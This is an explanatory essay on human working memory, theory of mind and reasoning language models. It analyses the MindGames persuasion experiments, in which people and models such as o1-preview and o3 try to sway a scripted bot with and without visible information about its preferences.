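# Working memory and the comparison of human and AI social reasoning

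## What are working memory, theory of mind and reasoning models?

In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) had people and language models play the same persuasion game. OpenAI's model o1-preview easily beat the people when the game displayed what the other player knew and wanted, but lost to them when it had to ask. The researchers suggested that the game had strained the people's working memory, the small store in which a person holds and manipulates information while doing a task, and that the model had faced no such strain.

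### Theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to understand and predict behaviour in terms of beliefs, desires and other mental states. The best-known test of it is the false-belief task, which developmental psychologists introduced in papers published in 1983 and 1985. In the usual version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. The person being tested is then asked where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. The correct answer is the basket, because Sally does not know that the marble was moved. Someone who ignores Sally's belief and considers only where the marble really is will answer "the box".

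Someone could give the right answer without reasoning about beliefs, though. In *Planning with Theory of Mind*, Ho, Saxe and Cushman (2022) point out that a person could instead apply a rule learned from experience, such as that people go to the place where they last saw the thing they want. Ho and colleagues call this kind of knowledge a predictive model because it records only which events tend to go together. They reserve the term "theory of mind" for a causal model of how perceptions, beliefs and desires combine to produce a person's actions.

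Their example shows why the difference matters. Harold wants lunch from a Lebanese food truck. He saw it in the north lot this morning, but it has since moved to the south lot. His friend Grace can predict by rule of thumb that he will walk north. Now suppose she wants him to find the truck. She has noticed that he uses the south door only on days when the truck is in the south lot, so the door is an excellent predictor of where he will eat. But urging him to leave by the south door would not help, because he would still believe the truck was in the north lot and would turn round and walk there. Grace has to change his belief, which she can do by telling him to look out of the south window, where he will see the truck.

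Grace is using planning theory of mind here, which means using an understanding of someone's mental states to plan actions that change what they believe or do. Persuasion is an everyday example. A follow-up study, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of talking someone into a vegan diet. It helps to know whether the person values animal welfare, worries about the environment or spends a lot of time cooking. A persuader who learns by asking that the person cares about the climate and hates cooking will talk about emissions and quick recipes.

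That conversation involves two tasks: elicitation, which is finding out the other person's mental states, and computation, which is working out which facts will then change the person's choice. A persuader might be very good at working out what someone would do when given a full description of them, but never think to ask the questions needed to get that description.

People also influence each other without this kind of planning. Ho and colleagues note that if Harold smiles whenever Grace uses a certain phrase, she may come to use it more often out of habit, without any model of his mind. They think habit explains much of what people do to influence each other, and that people plan mainly when the goal is new or the circumstances have changed.

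### Working memory

Planning takes more mental effort than predicting. To predict what Harold will do, Grace only has to work out where he will probably go. To choose what to tell him, she has to hold several possible actions in working memory, along with how well each would turn out, and compare them. According to the research that Ho and colleagues review, people who are making plans respond slowly and do worse under mental load.

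Baddeley (2015), in *Looking Back*, says the function of working memory is "to hold information while working on it". The idea was older, but Baddeley and Hitch (1974), in *Working Memory*, gave it solid experimental support. They asked students to judge whether a sentence correctly described the order of two letters shown after it. For example, "A is not preceded by B", followed by AB, is true. The students solved these problems while also remembering something irrelevant to them.

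Remembering one or two extra letters made no reliable difference to students' speed. The effect of six letters depended on the instructions. Students who had to recall every letter for their reasoning to count took 4.73 seconds per problem, compared with 2.73 seconds without the load. Students who were told to treat both tasks as equally important hardly slowed down, but they recalled an average of only 3.7 of the six letters, compared with 5.5 when they had no problem to solve before recall. A memory load can evidently make people slower or more forgetful, so a test that records only speed or only recall will miss part of its effect.

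In a further experiment, the students repeated six random digits aloud while they reasoned. This increased their reasoning time from 2.79 to 4.27 seconds and slowed them most on the hardest sentences, the passive and negative ones. Repeatedly saying "the" slowed them far less, so the effort of speaking accounted for only a small part of the delay. Baddeley and Hitch concluded that the core of working memory is a limited "work space" that a person divides between storage and processing.

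When the students had six digits to repeat, they reasoned more slowly, but their error rate rose only from 8.1 to 10.3 per cent. In *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on*, Hitch, Allen and Baddeley (2024) call the interference moderate and "far from catastrophic". They explain this with a model in which short lists of words or digits have their own store, which a person refreshes by silently repeating the contents, while a separate "central executive" handles most of the control of attention. They add that early experiments gave little support to the idea of a trade-off between storage and processing within the executive. Showing that a task burdens memory is therefore not enough to explain failures on it. One also has to show that the burden is heavy enough, and of the right kind, to produce those failures.

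Storing information and manipulating it are different demands, though one task can require both. In *Social Working Memory*, Meyer and Lieberman (2012) describe a task in which people read the names of two, three or four of their friends, ranked them mentally on some trait, and then judged whether a statement about the ranking was true. Keeping the names in mind is storage, and putting them in order is manipulation. Similarly, a persuader who remembers that the other player dislikes delays is storing a fact. Working out which plan that player would pick after hearing one more fact requires manipulation, and the persuader must then store the result.

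Cowan (2000) estimated in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* that a person can store about four items, with population averages between three and five. He reviewed evidence published after a 1956 article by the psychologist George Miller, the source of the popular figure of seven, which Miller meant as a rough estimate. The items Cowan counts are chunks, which are groups of concepts strongly associated with one another and much more weakly associated with whatever else the person has in mind. In his example, the string fbicbsibmirs is twelve letters to a reader who sees no pattern in it, but a reader who notices FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS has only four chunks to hold and may recall the whole string.

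The figure of four also comes from restricted tests. Cowan left out procedures in which people must keep intermediate results in the same store as the items, such as the n-back task. In that task, a person compares each new item with the one that came n places earlier and has to keep updating the list, which is difficult even when n is three. He also left out tests in which the material stays in view during recall, since people can then empty the store and fill it again. These exclusions are not flaws in the estimate, but they mean it can't be read as a limit on scores in tasks outside the laboratory. A task with many intermediate steps leaves room for fewer than four chunks. If the facts are printed on the screen, a task may need less storage than the number of facts suggests.

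Psychologists still disagree about what limits working memory. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* sets out the two main positions. One is that working memory has a fixed number of slots, roughly four, and anything beyond them is lost. The other is that all items draw on a shared resource, with no fixed number of slots, and each item becomes less precise as more are added. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, places the limit on the temporary links between items. His participants made more errors as word lists grew longer, but they mostly confused words within the current list and very rarely produced a word from outside it. They remembered the words but lost track of which belonged where. This kind of error would be a serious problem for a persuader, who may easily remember three plans and three issues but must also remember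 which plan does what to which issue.

### What a language model has in its place

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses the text so far to compute which token is likely to come next, then adds one to the end. The text it can draw on, including its own output, is its context window. Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* describes this as the text a model can "look back on" and likens it to a "working memory".

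A context window is only partly like human working memory. A person who forgets what the other side said three messages ago can recover it only from a transcript, whereas a model still has the message word for word in its window at every step. The capacities are hard to compare because one is measured in tokens and the other in chunks, but the window's is clearly much larger. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide from the period of its Claude 4.6 models, gives a standard size of 200,000 tokens, enough for a long novel. The window itself provides only storage, however, and a model may not make good use of a fact stored there.

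A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers, and it can use this text to manipulate information. Suppose the window contains the facts that the other player dislikes delays and does not know that plan C causes them. The model can write down that hearing about the delays would lower C in the player's ranking. It can then use that line to work out whether plan A or plan B would come first, write down the result, and try another combination of facts if the wrong plan comes first. Each intermediate result stays in the window as text the model can return to. A person doing the same in their head has to remember the first result while working out the second.

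OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers that covers GPT-5.5, says that a model may write from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens for one problem. These tokens take up room in the context window. In an ordinary conversation, the system discards them after the model replies but keeps the messages for the next turn.

Models without this training can also write out steps if prompted to, and Moore and colleagues let all their models plan each message this way. But o1-preview differed from the others in its training and in the much greater length of its working, which the researchers describe as giving it "a much-expanded working memory". That phrase summarises the argument about memory, which treats text the model can reread as equivalent to what a person holds in mind, and so treats the model as having far more working memory than a person.

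### Ability and test scores

To compare people with models, researchers infer an ability from a score, which can understate or overstate it. Psychologists and linguists call the ability competence and its display on a particular occasion performance. A child may have the competence to understand that Sally is mistaken but still answer wrongly because they lost track of the story or misunderstood the question. Someone can also answer correctly without understanding belief, by applying the rule that people look for things where they last saw them.

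An auxiliary demand is something a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. In the false-belief task, following the story and understanding the question are auxiliary demands. A heavy auxiliary demand makes people look less able than they are. Moore and colleagues treat the memory load of their game as one, writing that it "may deflate performance".

A confound is a second difference between two groups or conditions that could explain a result credited to the first. If one class takes an exam with its notes and another without, a gap in their marks is weak evidence that one class understood the subject better. Open-ended persuasion has a similar problem as a test of theory of mind. A persuader may succeed by understanding the listener, but Moore and colleagues point out that stock arguments, rhetorical technique or new facts could also work.

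An auxiliary demand becomes a confound when it affects one side of a comparison more than the other. If a memory load lowered people's and models' scores equally, the gap between them would still reflect a difference in social reasoning. If it lowers people's scores a lot and models' scores hardly at all, the gap combines a difference in social reasoning with a difference in memory. More memory should help a model in both forms of the persuasion game, so it could explain why models did better when the other player's mental state was shown. It cannot explain why people did better when they had to ask about it, because the models had the memory advantage there too.

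## What did the hidden-information persuasion experiment find?

In MindGames, the persuasion game in Moore and colleagues' 2025 study, one player, the persuader, tries to change the other player's choice. People and language models played the persuader, and a scripted program called the rational bot played the other player, the target. People won 29 per cent of their games when they had to find out the facts and preferences the bot had been given, and 22 per cent when the screen showed this information. OpenAI's o1-preview won 78 per cent with the information on the screen and no more than about 20 per cent without it.

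### How the game works

The target has to choose one of three proposals. In one of the game's five cover stories, the proposals are policies on language models, and each may raise, lower or leave unchanged each of three attributes: safety and control, development speed, and public trust. The other stories concern settlements on the Moon, ocean energy, school reform and a school lunch menu. The persuader knows all nine effects of the three proposals on the three attributes, while the target starts with only five.

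The instructions tell the persuader which proposal to argue for, and people earned an extra dollar each time the target chose it. The persuader must send eight messages of up to 300 characters each, so someone who wins the target over with the third message must still send five more without undoing the result. The instructions warn that the other player may have any preferences, may not know everything about the proposals, and may change its mind on learning certain facts, but they do not suggest asking it questions.

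The rational bot likes, dislikes or is indifferent to each attribute. It adds up the effects it knows about, counts unknown effects as zero, and picks the proposal with the highest total. If proposals tie for first place, it stays with the one it preferred earlier.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, checks each message to the bot for disclosures and appeals. A disclosure is a statement that gives the bot a fact about a proposal. An appeal is a question about what the bot likes, what it knows or which proposal it currently prefers. The bot repeats disclosures back and answers appeals truthfully, but it volunteers nothing. If a message contains neither, the bot gives a stock reply describing itself as perfectly rational, so flattery and rhetoric have no effect. The bot is also naive: it never considers why a persuader might be leaving something out.

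This set-up depends on GPT-4o reading the messages correctly. For their 2026 follow-up, Moore and colleagues compared its labels with a human reader's on 74 turns. The two agreed about whether the message contained an appeal on 95 per cent of turns, and about disclosures on 89 per cent. In every disagreement about disclosures, GPT-4o had missed one, which would leave the bot without a fact the persuader had tried to give it. An attentive persuader could notice this, because the bot would not repeat the fact back.

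In the game's REVEALED condition, a panel on the persuader's screen lists what the target likes and which effects it already knows. In the HIDDEN condition, the panel is missing, and the persuader can get the same information only by asking.

### A game with numbers

The researchers used a program to generate 10,000 games and drew 100 of them at random. In every game, the target starts out preferring one of the two proposals that the persuader does not want, and would switch to the second if it learned everything. It chooses the persuader's proposal only if it learns two particular facts without also learning the facts that favour the second proposal. The second proposal is included so that the persuader cannot win by telling the target everything. The researchers chose three attributes because two would have allowed only 56 different games, compared with tens of thousands for three.

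Here is a game that meets these conditions. The persuader wants proposal A, and the target likes attributes x, y and z equally, so it counts an increase in any of them as +1 and a decrease as −1. Asterisks mark the four effects the target does not know at the start.

| Proposal | x | y | z | Total with full information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1* | +1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | +1* | +1* | +1 | 3 |
| C | +1 | −1* | +1 | 1 |

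When the target knows only the unmarked effects, it gives A and B one point each and C two points, so it picks C. The next table shows what happens as it learns more.

| What the persuader discloses | A | B | C | Target's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 2 | C |
| A's effect on x | 2 | 1 | 2 | C, because ties go to the earlier choice |
| C's effect on y | 1 | 1 | 1 | C, for the same reason |
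| Both of these | 2 | 1 | 1 | A |
| Everything | 2 | 3 | 1 | B |

To win, the persuader has to praise A, criticise C and keep quiet about B. In REVEALED, a persuader could work this out from the panel and win with a single message. In HIDDEN, a persuader who starts talking before asking anything does not know whether the target likes x. If the target disliked x, the same disclosure would count against A.

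### What counts as chance

The target chooses among three proposals, but a persuader with no skill would win much less than a third of the time, because the target never starts on the persuader's proposal and never ends there if it learns everything. Moore and colleagues estimated how often a persuader would win by disclosing facts at random. Of the nine effects, the persuader needs two to be revealed, two others would ruin the attempt if revealed, and the other five make no difference.

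Suppose the persuader draws one of the nine facts at random n times and may draw the same fact again. Each draw avoids the two ruinous facts with probability 7/9, so all n draws avoid them with probability (7/9)ⁿ. In those cases the draws are spread evenly over the other seven facts. A particular one of the needed facts then fails to come up with probability (6/7)ⁿ, and both fail to come up with probability (5/7)ⁿ. Adding the chance of missing each needed fact counts the cases where both are missing twice, so the calculation has to take one copy away. The chance of missing at least one is 2(6/7)ⁿ − (5/7)ⁿ, and the chance of winning is:

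P(win) = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

This chance is 2.5 per cent with two draws and peaks at 7.5 per cent (0.221 × 0.340) with six. Further draws lower it overall, to 3.4 per cent with twelve, because they are increasingly likely to turn up a ruinous fact.

The formula is slightly too strict for the game above. If the target has already moved to A and then learns just one of B's two missing effects, A and B tie at two points and the target stays with A. The researchers allowed for some error by testing scores against 10 per cent instead of 7.5 per cent.

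However, a score above the 10 per cent expected from random disclosure does not by itself prove that a persuader worked out the target's beliefs and desires. In the same game, a persuader could ask only which proposal the target prefers, hear that it is C, and then disclose everything about A and C and nothing about B. This would win without the persuader knowing anything else about what the target likes. A persuader who asked nothing, chose at random whether to withhold the facts about B or C, and disclosed the rest would win half the time. Whether either strategy works in another game depends on which facts the target lacks.

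### The scores

Moore and colleagues recruited 124 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played up to five games, with a new cover story each time, and the researchers ended up with 202 games in HIDDEN and 199 in REVEALED. Each of the five models played 200 games per condition. The reasoning models were o1-preview and the Chinese company DeepSeek's DeepSeek-R1, and the other three were GPT-4o and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. The follow-up added o3, a later reasoning model from OpenAI, and compared it with the same human games.

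| Persuader | HIDDEN | REVEALED |
|---|---|---|
| People | 29% | 22% |
| o1-preview | 10% to 20% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | similar to o1-preview | about 70% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 | similar to o1-preview | 20% or less |
| o3 | 6% | 65% |

The researchers expected people to do better in REVEALED, where the panel made asking unnecessary. They did slightly worse, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.071). Some people never won a game and others won every one, and few performed close to the average.

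Reasoning models did far better than the other models in REVEALED, but this advantage disappeared in HIDDEN. This suggests that reasoning training produced the high REVEALED scores, and shows that it did little to help when the model had to discover the target's preferences.

o1-preview's score in HIDDEN is given as a range because the researchers report inconsistent figures in their text. They write that its score rose by 68 points from HIDDEN to REVEALED, which implies 10 per cent in HIDDEN. They also write that people beat it by 11 points in HIDDEN, which implies 18 per cent, and in a passage about prompts they give its usual score as 20 per cent. Their statistical tests fit the higher figures better. With about 200 games on each side, a simple comparison of people's 29 per cent with 18 per cent for o1-preview gives a gap of about 2.6 standard errors, close to the 2.75 they report, while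 using 10 per cent would give about 4.6.

The correct figure matters for the claim that o1-preview did no better than chance, which was 10 per cent. Using a statistical model that allowed success to vary between cover stories, the researchers found that its score was not reliably above that level (p = 0.133). But a score of 18 per cent would mean 36 wins in 200 games, which would be clearly above 10 per cent on a simple test. The claim that o1-preview was playing at random is therefore less secure than the claim that people beat it in HIDDEN, which holds for any of the three figures.

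The result for o3 is less doubtful. Its 6 per cent success rate was not reliably different from 10 per cent (p = 0.078) and was close to the 7.5 per cent that random disclosure can achieve at best. Moore and colleagues had predicted that o3 would beat chance in HIDDEN because it was more advanced than o1-preview, but it did worse than o1-preview in both conditions.

Two features of the human data affect the comparison. The researchers first ran both conditions at the same time, but an error forced them to collect the REVEALED games again later. People could also learn from one game to the next, and some started to win after their first attempt, while the models began every game with no record of earlier ones. Practice could therefore have helped only the humans, though they played just 3.2 games each on average, which limits the benefit.

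The version of o3 in the follow-up dates from April 2025, and neither paper reports a score for a model from late 2025 or 2026, so the results cannot show how a current model would play. NeurIPS's *The MindGames Challenge* is a separate competition that shares the name. In it, language-model agents play several games of social deduction and coordination.

### Who asked, and who told

In HIDDEN, people and models differed most clearly in their first messages. People disclosed an average of half a fact, while o1-preview disclosed 2.3. People asked about roughly one of the target's preferences and 1.7 of the things it might know, compared with 0.6 of each for o1-preview.

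Human persuaders asked about everything the target knew and wanted in about 40 per cent of games, while the models did so in 0 to 23 per cent. The count is generous because it includes the question "What is your top choice?", whose answer depends on both the target's knowledge and its preferences. Excluding such questions lowers the figures for both people and models, but people still ask about everything far more often than the models do.

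People asked about everything in about 40 per cent of HIDDEN games but won only 29 per cent, so at least one game in ten was lost by someone who had asked. Those people either failed to work out which facts to disclose or worked it out and made a mistake later. People also asked at a similar rate in REVEALED, where the panel had already shown them the answers. They may not have trusted the panel or taken it in, or asking may simply be what people do in a conversation.

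In HIDDEN, no one had persuaded the target after one message, but 20 per cent of people had after three and 29 per cent had by the end. o1-preview's success rate hardly changed between its first message and its eighth, so it gained almost nothing from the target's replies. In about an eighth of HIDDEN games, it disclosed so much that the target settled permanently on the rival proposal, which almost never happened in REVEALED. Most of its losses were therefore in games it could still have won.

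For o3, Moore and colleagues give average counts per game:

| | Appeals, HIDDEN | Disclosures, HIDDEN | Appeals, REVEALED | Disclosures, REVEALED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6.1 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| o3 | 4.7 | 5.4 | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The researchers conclude that people gathered information and then disclosed selectively, while o3 disclosed a lot after gathering less information. A calculation with the same nine facts supports this conclusion. Someone who disclosed two or three different facts at random would win between 3 and 6 per cent of games. People disclosed about that many and won 29 per cent, so they must often have chosen well. Someone who disclosed five or six different facts at random would win between 6 and 8 per cent, which is close to o3's win rate.

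The researchers also argue that o3 was not very sensitive to what it knew about the target, because its behaviour changed less between the conditions than people's did. The counts support this only in part. When the panel was available, appeals fell by 44 per cent for people and 30 per cent for o3, so o3 did ask more when it had more to find out. Its disclosures are better evidence for the claim, because it gave away more facts in HIDDEN, where it had less idea what effect they would have, than in REVEALED.

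Two games from the follow-up illustrate these averages. In one HIDDEN game, a person arguing for proposal A first asked which proposal the bot was choosing, and learned that it was C. They then asked what it liked and disliked, and learned that it disliked all three attributes: student achievement, teacher satisfaction and economic competitiveness. The person then made the mistake of telling the bot that A would raise student achievement. Next, they told it that A would lower economic competitiveness and C would raise it, and the bot switched to A. The person never mentioned B or asked what the bot knew about the proposals.

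In the other game, o3 opened with four facts and no questions. It praised proposal A for speeding up the development of language models and raising public trust in them. It did not ask how the bot felt about speed and trust until its fourth message, and then learned that the bot disliked both. It went back to arguing that faster progress and more trust would be good. Later it told the bot that A's effect on safety was about three times as large as its other effects, although effects in the game have no sizes. The bot did not switch. By this point o3 had asked the right question and received a truthful answer, so the remaining problems were that it had already disclosed facts it could not take back and that it kept arguing against preferences the bot could not change.

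### Four changes to the prompt

To find out why the models failed in HIDDEN, Moore and colleagues tried four other versions of the game. Each model played each version only 20 times, and no human participants played them.

One version removed all references to minds. It recast the persuader as a scientist who needed an automated screening system to approve an experiment, and its instructions avoided words such as "think" and "believe". Another added a hint that the persuader might want to ask what the other player liked and knew. A third included a complete example of a game in which the persuader asked about everything and then disclosed only the necessary facts. The last replaced free conversation with a form that the model filled in on each turn. Its fixed options were to ask about preferences, ask about knowledge, ask for the current ranking or disclose facts, and the model could choose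 any combination.

o1-preview won 60 per cent of the time with the example game and 80 per cent with the menu, the latter close to its usual score in REVEALED. DeepSeek-R1 improved only with the menu. GPT-4o and the Llama models did not win more often in any of the four versions, although every version led them to ask more questions, in some cases in every game. They could not use the answers they received, which is consistent with their low scores in REVEALED.

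These results separate asking for information from working out what to disclose. The non-reasoning models could be led to do the first but still not the second, while o1-preview did both once it had the list of possible moves. Twenty games is a small sample, but o1-preview's 16 wins give a plausible range of roughly 58 to 92 per cent, far above any of the figures for its usual HIDDEN score.

But the menu did more than show the model that it could ask questions. It also removed the need to phrase them in ordinary language, and it removed GPT-4o from the game, since the bot could read the form directly. Some of the improvement may have come from clearer communication between the players. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the example game tripled the score while keeping free conversation. It is harder to explain why the researchers found no improvement from the hint, which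 gave the models much the same information about questions as the menu did. Knowing that they could ask questions was apparently not enough for the models to plan a game around the answers.

### A causal model or learned associations?

Moore and colleagues think these results reflect a difference in kind between human and machine theory of mind. In the follow-up, they argue that people have the kind of causal model that Ho and colleagues describe, notice where their model of a target is incomplete, and look for what is missing. They think o3 relies instead on learned associations, which can be enough when the screen displays the target's preferences but don't lead a persuader to ask about preferences it cannot see. They also considered that memory load may have lowered people's scores.

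The paper's account of REVEALED is plausible. In the worked game, a persuader could win by finding and disclosing every unknown effect that makes A look better or C look worse, without simulating how the target's ranking changes after each fact. A score of 78 per cent in that condition is thus weak evidence of planning theory of mind, although it shows that o1-preview could match facts to preferences much more reliably than people did.

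The menu result is harder to reconcile with Moore and colleagues' claim in the 2025 paper that planning theory of mind "appears cleanly present in humans and absent in LLMs". "Absent" is too strong, because o1-preview showed this ability in 16 of 20 games when it had a list of moves. The target's preferences were still hidden, and the model still had to choose to ask, interpret the replies and decide what to disclose. A more cautious reading is that o1-preview could plan around another player's beliefs and desires but seldom started to do so in open conversation.

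The researchers argue that asking the right question is an essential part of theory of mind, because it implies an accurate model of the other person. On that view, a persuader who needs a menu as a reminder that others have preferences lacks what the game was built to detect. The disagreement is over whether theory of mind includes the habit of using it as well as the ability. The human players had both, at least in a good share of their games. But a test in which the persuader must think of the questions unaided cannot distinguish a model that lacks the ability from one that lacks the habit.

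It is also unclear whether the models failed because they reason poorly about minds. Moore and colleagues write that the models seem unable to plan over multiple steps "in a partially-observed (social) world", and the brackets leave open whether the problem is specifically social. A model that does not ask a person what they want may also fail to check a machine's settings before operating it. The version with the automated screening system comes closest to testing this. If o1-preview's trouble were specific to beliefs and desires, presenting the target as a machine should have made the game easier. It asked more questions in that version, but the researchers report no gain in wins comparable to those from the menu or the example game. This result fits a general weakness in gathering information at least as well as a weakness in social reasoning, though 20 games are too few to rule either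 out.

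## Can working-memory limits explain the human scores?

In the limitations section of their 2025 paper, Moore and colleagues write that a persuader in MindGames must keep track of "up to seventeen pieces of information" while updating their picture of what the target thinks. They suggest that this load lowered people's scores and helps explain why some people won most of their games while others lost most of theirs. In an appendix, they add that with less to keep in mind, people might have won more often overall, and the panel might have produced a difference between REVEALED and HIDDEN. They write that reasoning models "do not have any working memory demands", citing o1-preview's 78 per cent in REVEALED as evidence.

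In the more cautious follow-up, Moore and colleagues list working memory as one of several possible explanations for the differences in performance. The others include weak multi-step planning, trouble keeping track of who knows what, and the bot's unhelpful way of talking.

If a memory load did lower people's scores, correcting for it would shrink o1-preview's 56-point lead in REVEALED and widen people's lead in HIDDEN.

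Working-memory limits could have led the researchers to miss a real benefit of the panel. Suppose half the players cannot cope with the game and lose with or without the panel, while the panel raises the other half's success rate from 58 to 70 per cent. The average would rise only from 29 to 35 per cent. With about 200 games in each condition, chance alone can easily produce a gap of that size.

But people did 7 points worse with the panel. A simple 95 per cent interval for the panel's effect runs from a loss of about 16 points to a gain of about 2. The true interval is wider because each person contributed several games, but a large benefit is still unlikely. A memory load that affected both conditions equally could make a benefit hard to see, but would not turn it into a loss.

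### What are the seventeen pieces of information?

Moore and colleagues do not list the seventeen items, but they are probably the nine effects of the proposals, the five effects that the target already knows, and the target's attitudes to the three attributes.

Seventeen items are far more than anyone can hold in working memory, whether the limit is four units, as Cowan estimates, or seven, the rival estimate that Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024) tested in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*. Yet some people won every game of MindGames they played, so winning cannot require holding all seventeen items in mind at once.

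People probably had to hold very few of the items in memory. Moore and colleagues' screenshot shows the persuader's facts and the panel next to the conversation, which suggests that all seventeen items stayed in view in REVEALED. In HIDDEN, the nine effects stayed in view, and the persuader could look back at the bot's answers in the conversation. Keeping information outside the head like this is called cognitive offloading. According to *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, it frees the resources that people would otherwise use to hold the information. *Offloading items from memory* reports that people reliably do better on memory tasks when they can offload.

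The persuader still has to combine the facts shown on a screen. *Genetic Basis of a Cognitive Complexity Metric* says that young adults can relate only about four entities in a single decision. Judging one disclosure already comes close to that limit, since the persuader has to relate a proposal, an attribute, the direction of the effect and the target's attitude to the attribute. Predicting the target's choice takes more work, because the target lacks four facts and the persuader can disclose or withhold each one, which gives 16 combinations. Evaluating all three proposals under every combination means calculating 48 totals.

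People can often avoid overload by splitting a task into steps and doing them one after another, a strategy that *Planning Following Stroke* calls segmentation. MindGames allows a very simple version of this. A persuader who wants proposal A and knows the target's three attitudes can go through the nine effects one at a time, disclosing each one that makes A look better to the target, or B or C look worse, and withholding the rest.

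This rule always wins. The bot adds up effects, so each of these disclosures either improves A's position against a rival or, if the bot already had the fact, changes nothing. No other selection of facts can put A further ahead of either B or C. The researchers built every game so that some selection puts A first, which means the rule's selection must too.

The rule also makes part of the seventeen unnecessary. A persuader who follows it does not need to know which five effects the target started with, because repeating a known fact does no harm. Because of how the bot adds up effects, a persuader in HIDDEN can win consistently by asking only what the bot likes and dislikes, contrary to Moore and colleagues, who write that the persuader must also ask what it knows.

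The game can therefore put very little load on memory if the persuader finds a good method. Memory may still matter for finding it, because people had to work out how the target decides while reading unfamiliar instructions and carrying on a conversation. But showing the facts more clearly would help someone who knows the method and loses track of the facts much more than someone who never finds the method.

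### Did the models face no memory load?

o1-preview's high score in REVEALED shows that it met the game's demands on memory, but it doesn't show that there were none. A person who multiplies 17 by 6 correctly in their head has still used working memory. Nor was the score perfect. o1-preview lost about 44 of its 200 REVEALED games and o3 lost about 70, although a single well-chosen message could have won any of them. Models that reason in writing can also lose accuracy when they have to track more changes in what others know or believe, as Ackerman (2026) found in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*.

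GPT-4o's score is more informative about what memory contributed. It had the same facts in its context window as o1-preview, word for word, and still won no more than 20 per cent of its REVEALED games. The Llama models did no better. Having all the facts was not enough, so the reasoning models' advantage must have come from how they used the facts.

Part of that advantage may have come from having space to write out intermediate results. The prompt gave every model 300 characters, or about fifty words, to plan each message before writing it. That is enough for nine very short checks but not for 48 totals. o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 could also reason at length before they wrote the plan. GPT-4o may have lacked this space or the training to use it well, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

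Either explanation concerns computation rather than storage. People won 22 per cent of their REVEALED games, similar to models that had perfect access to every fact, so forgetting is not needed to explain a score that low. A memory explanation for people is more plausible if it concerns the intermediate steps, such as remembering that a disclosure would bring A level with C while working out what it would do to B. People playing online could have written those steps down, but the researchers do not report whether anyone did.

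### Elicitation and computation

In the follow-up, Moore and colleagues divide the game into elicitation and computation, and suggest that o3 is good at computation and poor at elicitation. They think people have the opposite problem, and that computation limits them once they know the target's mental states.

A small model makes this account easier to check. Let c be the probability that a persuader who has the target's mental states goes on to win. Let e be the probability that a persuader in HIDDEN finds them out in time to use them. If the two steps are independent, and computation is equally hard in both conditions, then:

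REVEALED success = c

HIDDEN success = e × c

For o3, c is 0.65 and e is 0.06 / 0.65, or about 0.09. For o1-preview, c is 0.78 and e is between 0.13 and 0.26, depending on which of its reported HIDDEN scores is correct. These figures fit the suggestion that the models computed well and elicited badly. The values of e may even be too high, because a persuader who discloses facts at random can win up to 7.5 per cent of games without finding out anything.

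For people, c is 0.22 and e is 0.29 / 0.22, or about 1.3. A probability can't be greater than 1, so either the model is wrong about people or the scores are misleading.

Chance could account for some of this. The two human scores do not differ significantly, and if people's true success rate was the same in both conditions, at about 25 per cent, e would be 1. But even then, people in HIDDEN would always have found out what they needed, which is hard to believe because they asked about everything in only about 40 per cent of games.

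People may also let the bot do some of the computing. If a persuader asks after each disclosure which proposal the bot prefers, the bot adds up the totals and reports the ranking. In one REVEALED game from the follow-up, the bot wanted teacher satisfaction to be lower. A person arguing for proposal C told the bot that C would lower it, then asked whether they could go with C. The bot replied that B and C were now tied and that it would stay with B. The person then told it that B would raise teacher satisfaction, and the bot switched to C without the person ever having to calculate a total.

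*Planning Following Stroke* gives the example of a driver who reads speed off a dial instead of dividing distance by time. This takes less mental effort, but the dial does not show how the speed would change over a different distance or time. Similarly, the bot's ranking shows a persuader which proposal is ahead but not which fact would change the order, so the persuader still has to choose what to disclose next.

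Asking for the ranking explains how people might win without much computation, but not why they would do better in HIDDEN, because they could ask for it in both conditions. The published figures suggest that this strategy was at least as important in REVEALED. When Moore and colleagues left out questions about the ranking, the share of games in which people asked about everything fell further in REVEALED than in HIDDEN.

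The panel may also have made the game harder. It added eight statements to the screen, many in nearly the same words as the persuader's own list of effects. In HIDDEN, people received this information in smaller pieces, as answers to questions they had chosen to ask. If the longer display confused people, their score of 22 per cent would understate how well they could compute. This explanation is compatible with a memory limit, but there is no direct evidence for it.

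The simplest explanation is that many people made little use of the panel. They disclosed about as much with it as without it, and asked about everything in a similar share of games. Moore and colleagues suggest that people may have been inflexible and kept to a question-and-answer approach, which they note may suit real conversations better than this bot. Someone who ignores the panel is effectively playing HIDDEN, so their REVEALED score depends on both e and c and should be about equal to their HIDDEN score. But people can't have ignored the panel entirely, since they asked fewer questions when they had it.

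If the REVEALED score does not measure how well people compute, the size of any memory effect in HIDDEN depends on how often they found out what they needed. The next table shows the results for three values of e. It assumes that people who did not find out enough still won 5 per cent of the time, about the rate for someone making two or three random disclosures. The last column shows what people would score in HIDDEN if easing the memory load made them compute as well as o3 (c = 65 per cent).

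| Games in which people found out enough (e) | Computation success implied by the 29% score (c) | HIDDEN score if c were 65% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 65% | 29% |
| 70% | 39% | 47% |
| 100% | 29% | 65% |

The first row uses the share of games in which people asked about everything. If that value is right, people who had the information already used it as well as o3 did in REVEALED, and removing the memory load would not raise their score. The last row assumes that computation is the only obstacle, in which case removing the memory load could more than double their score.

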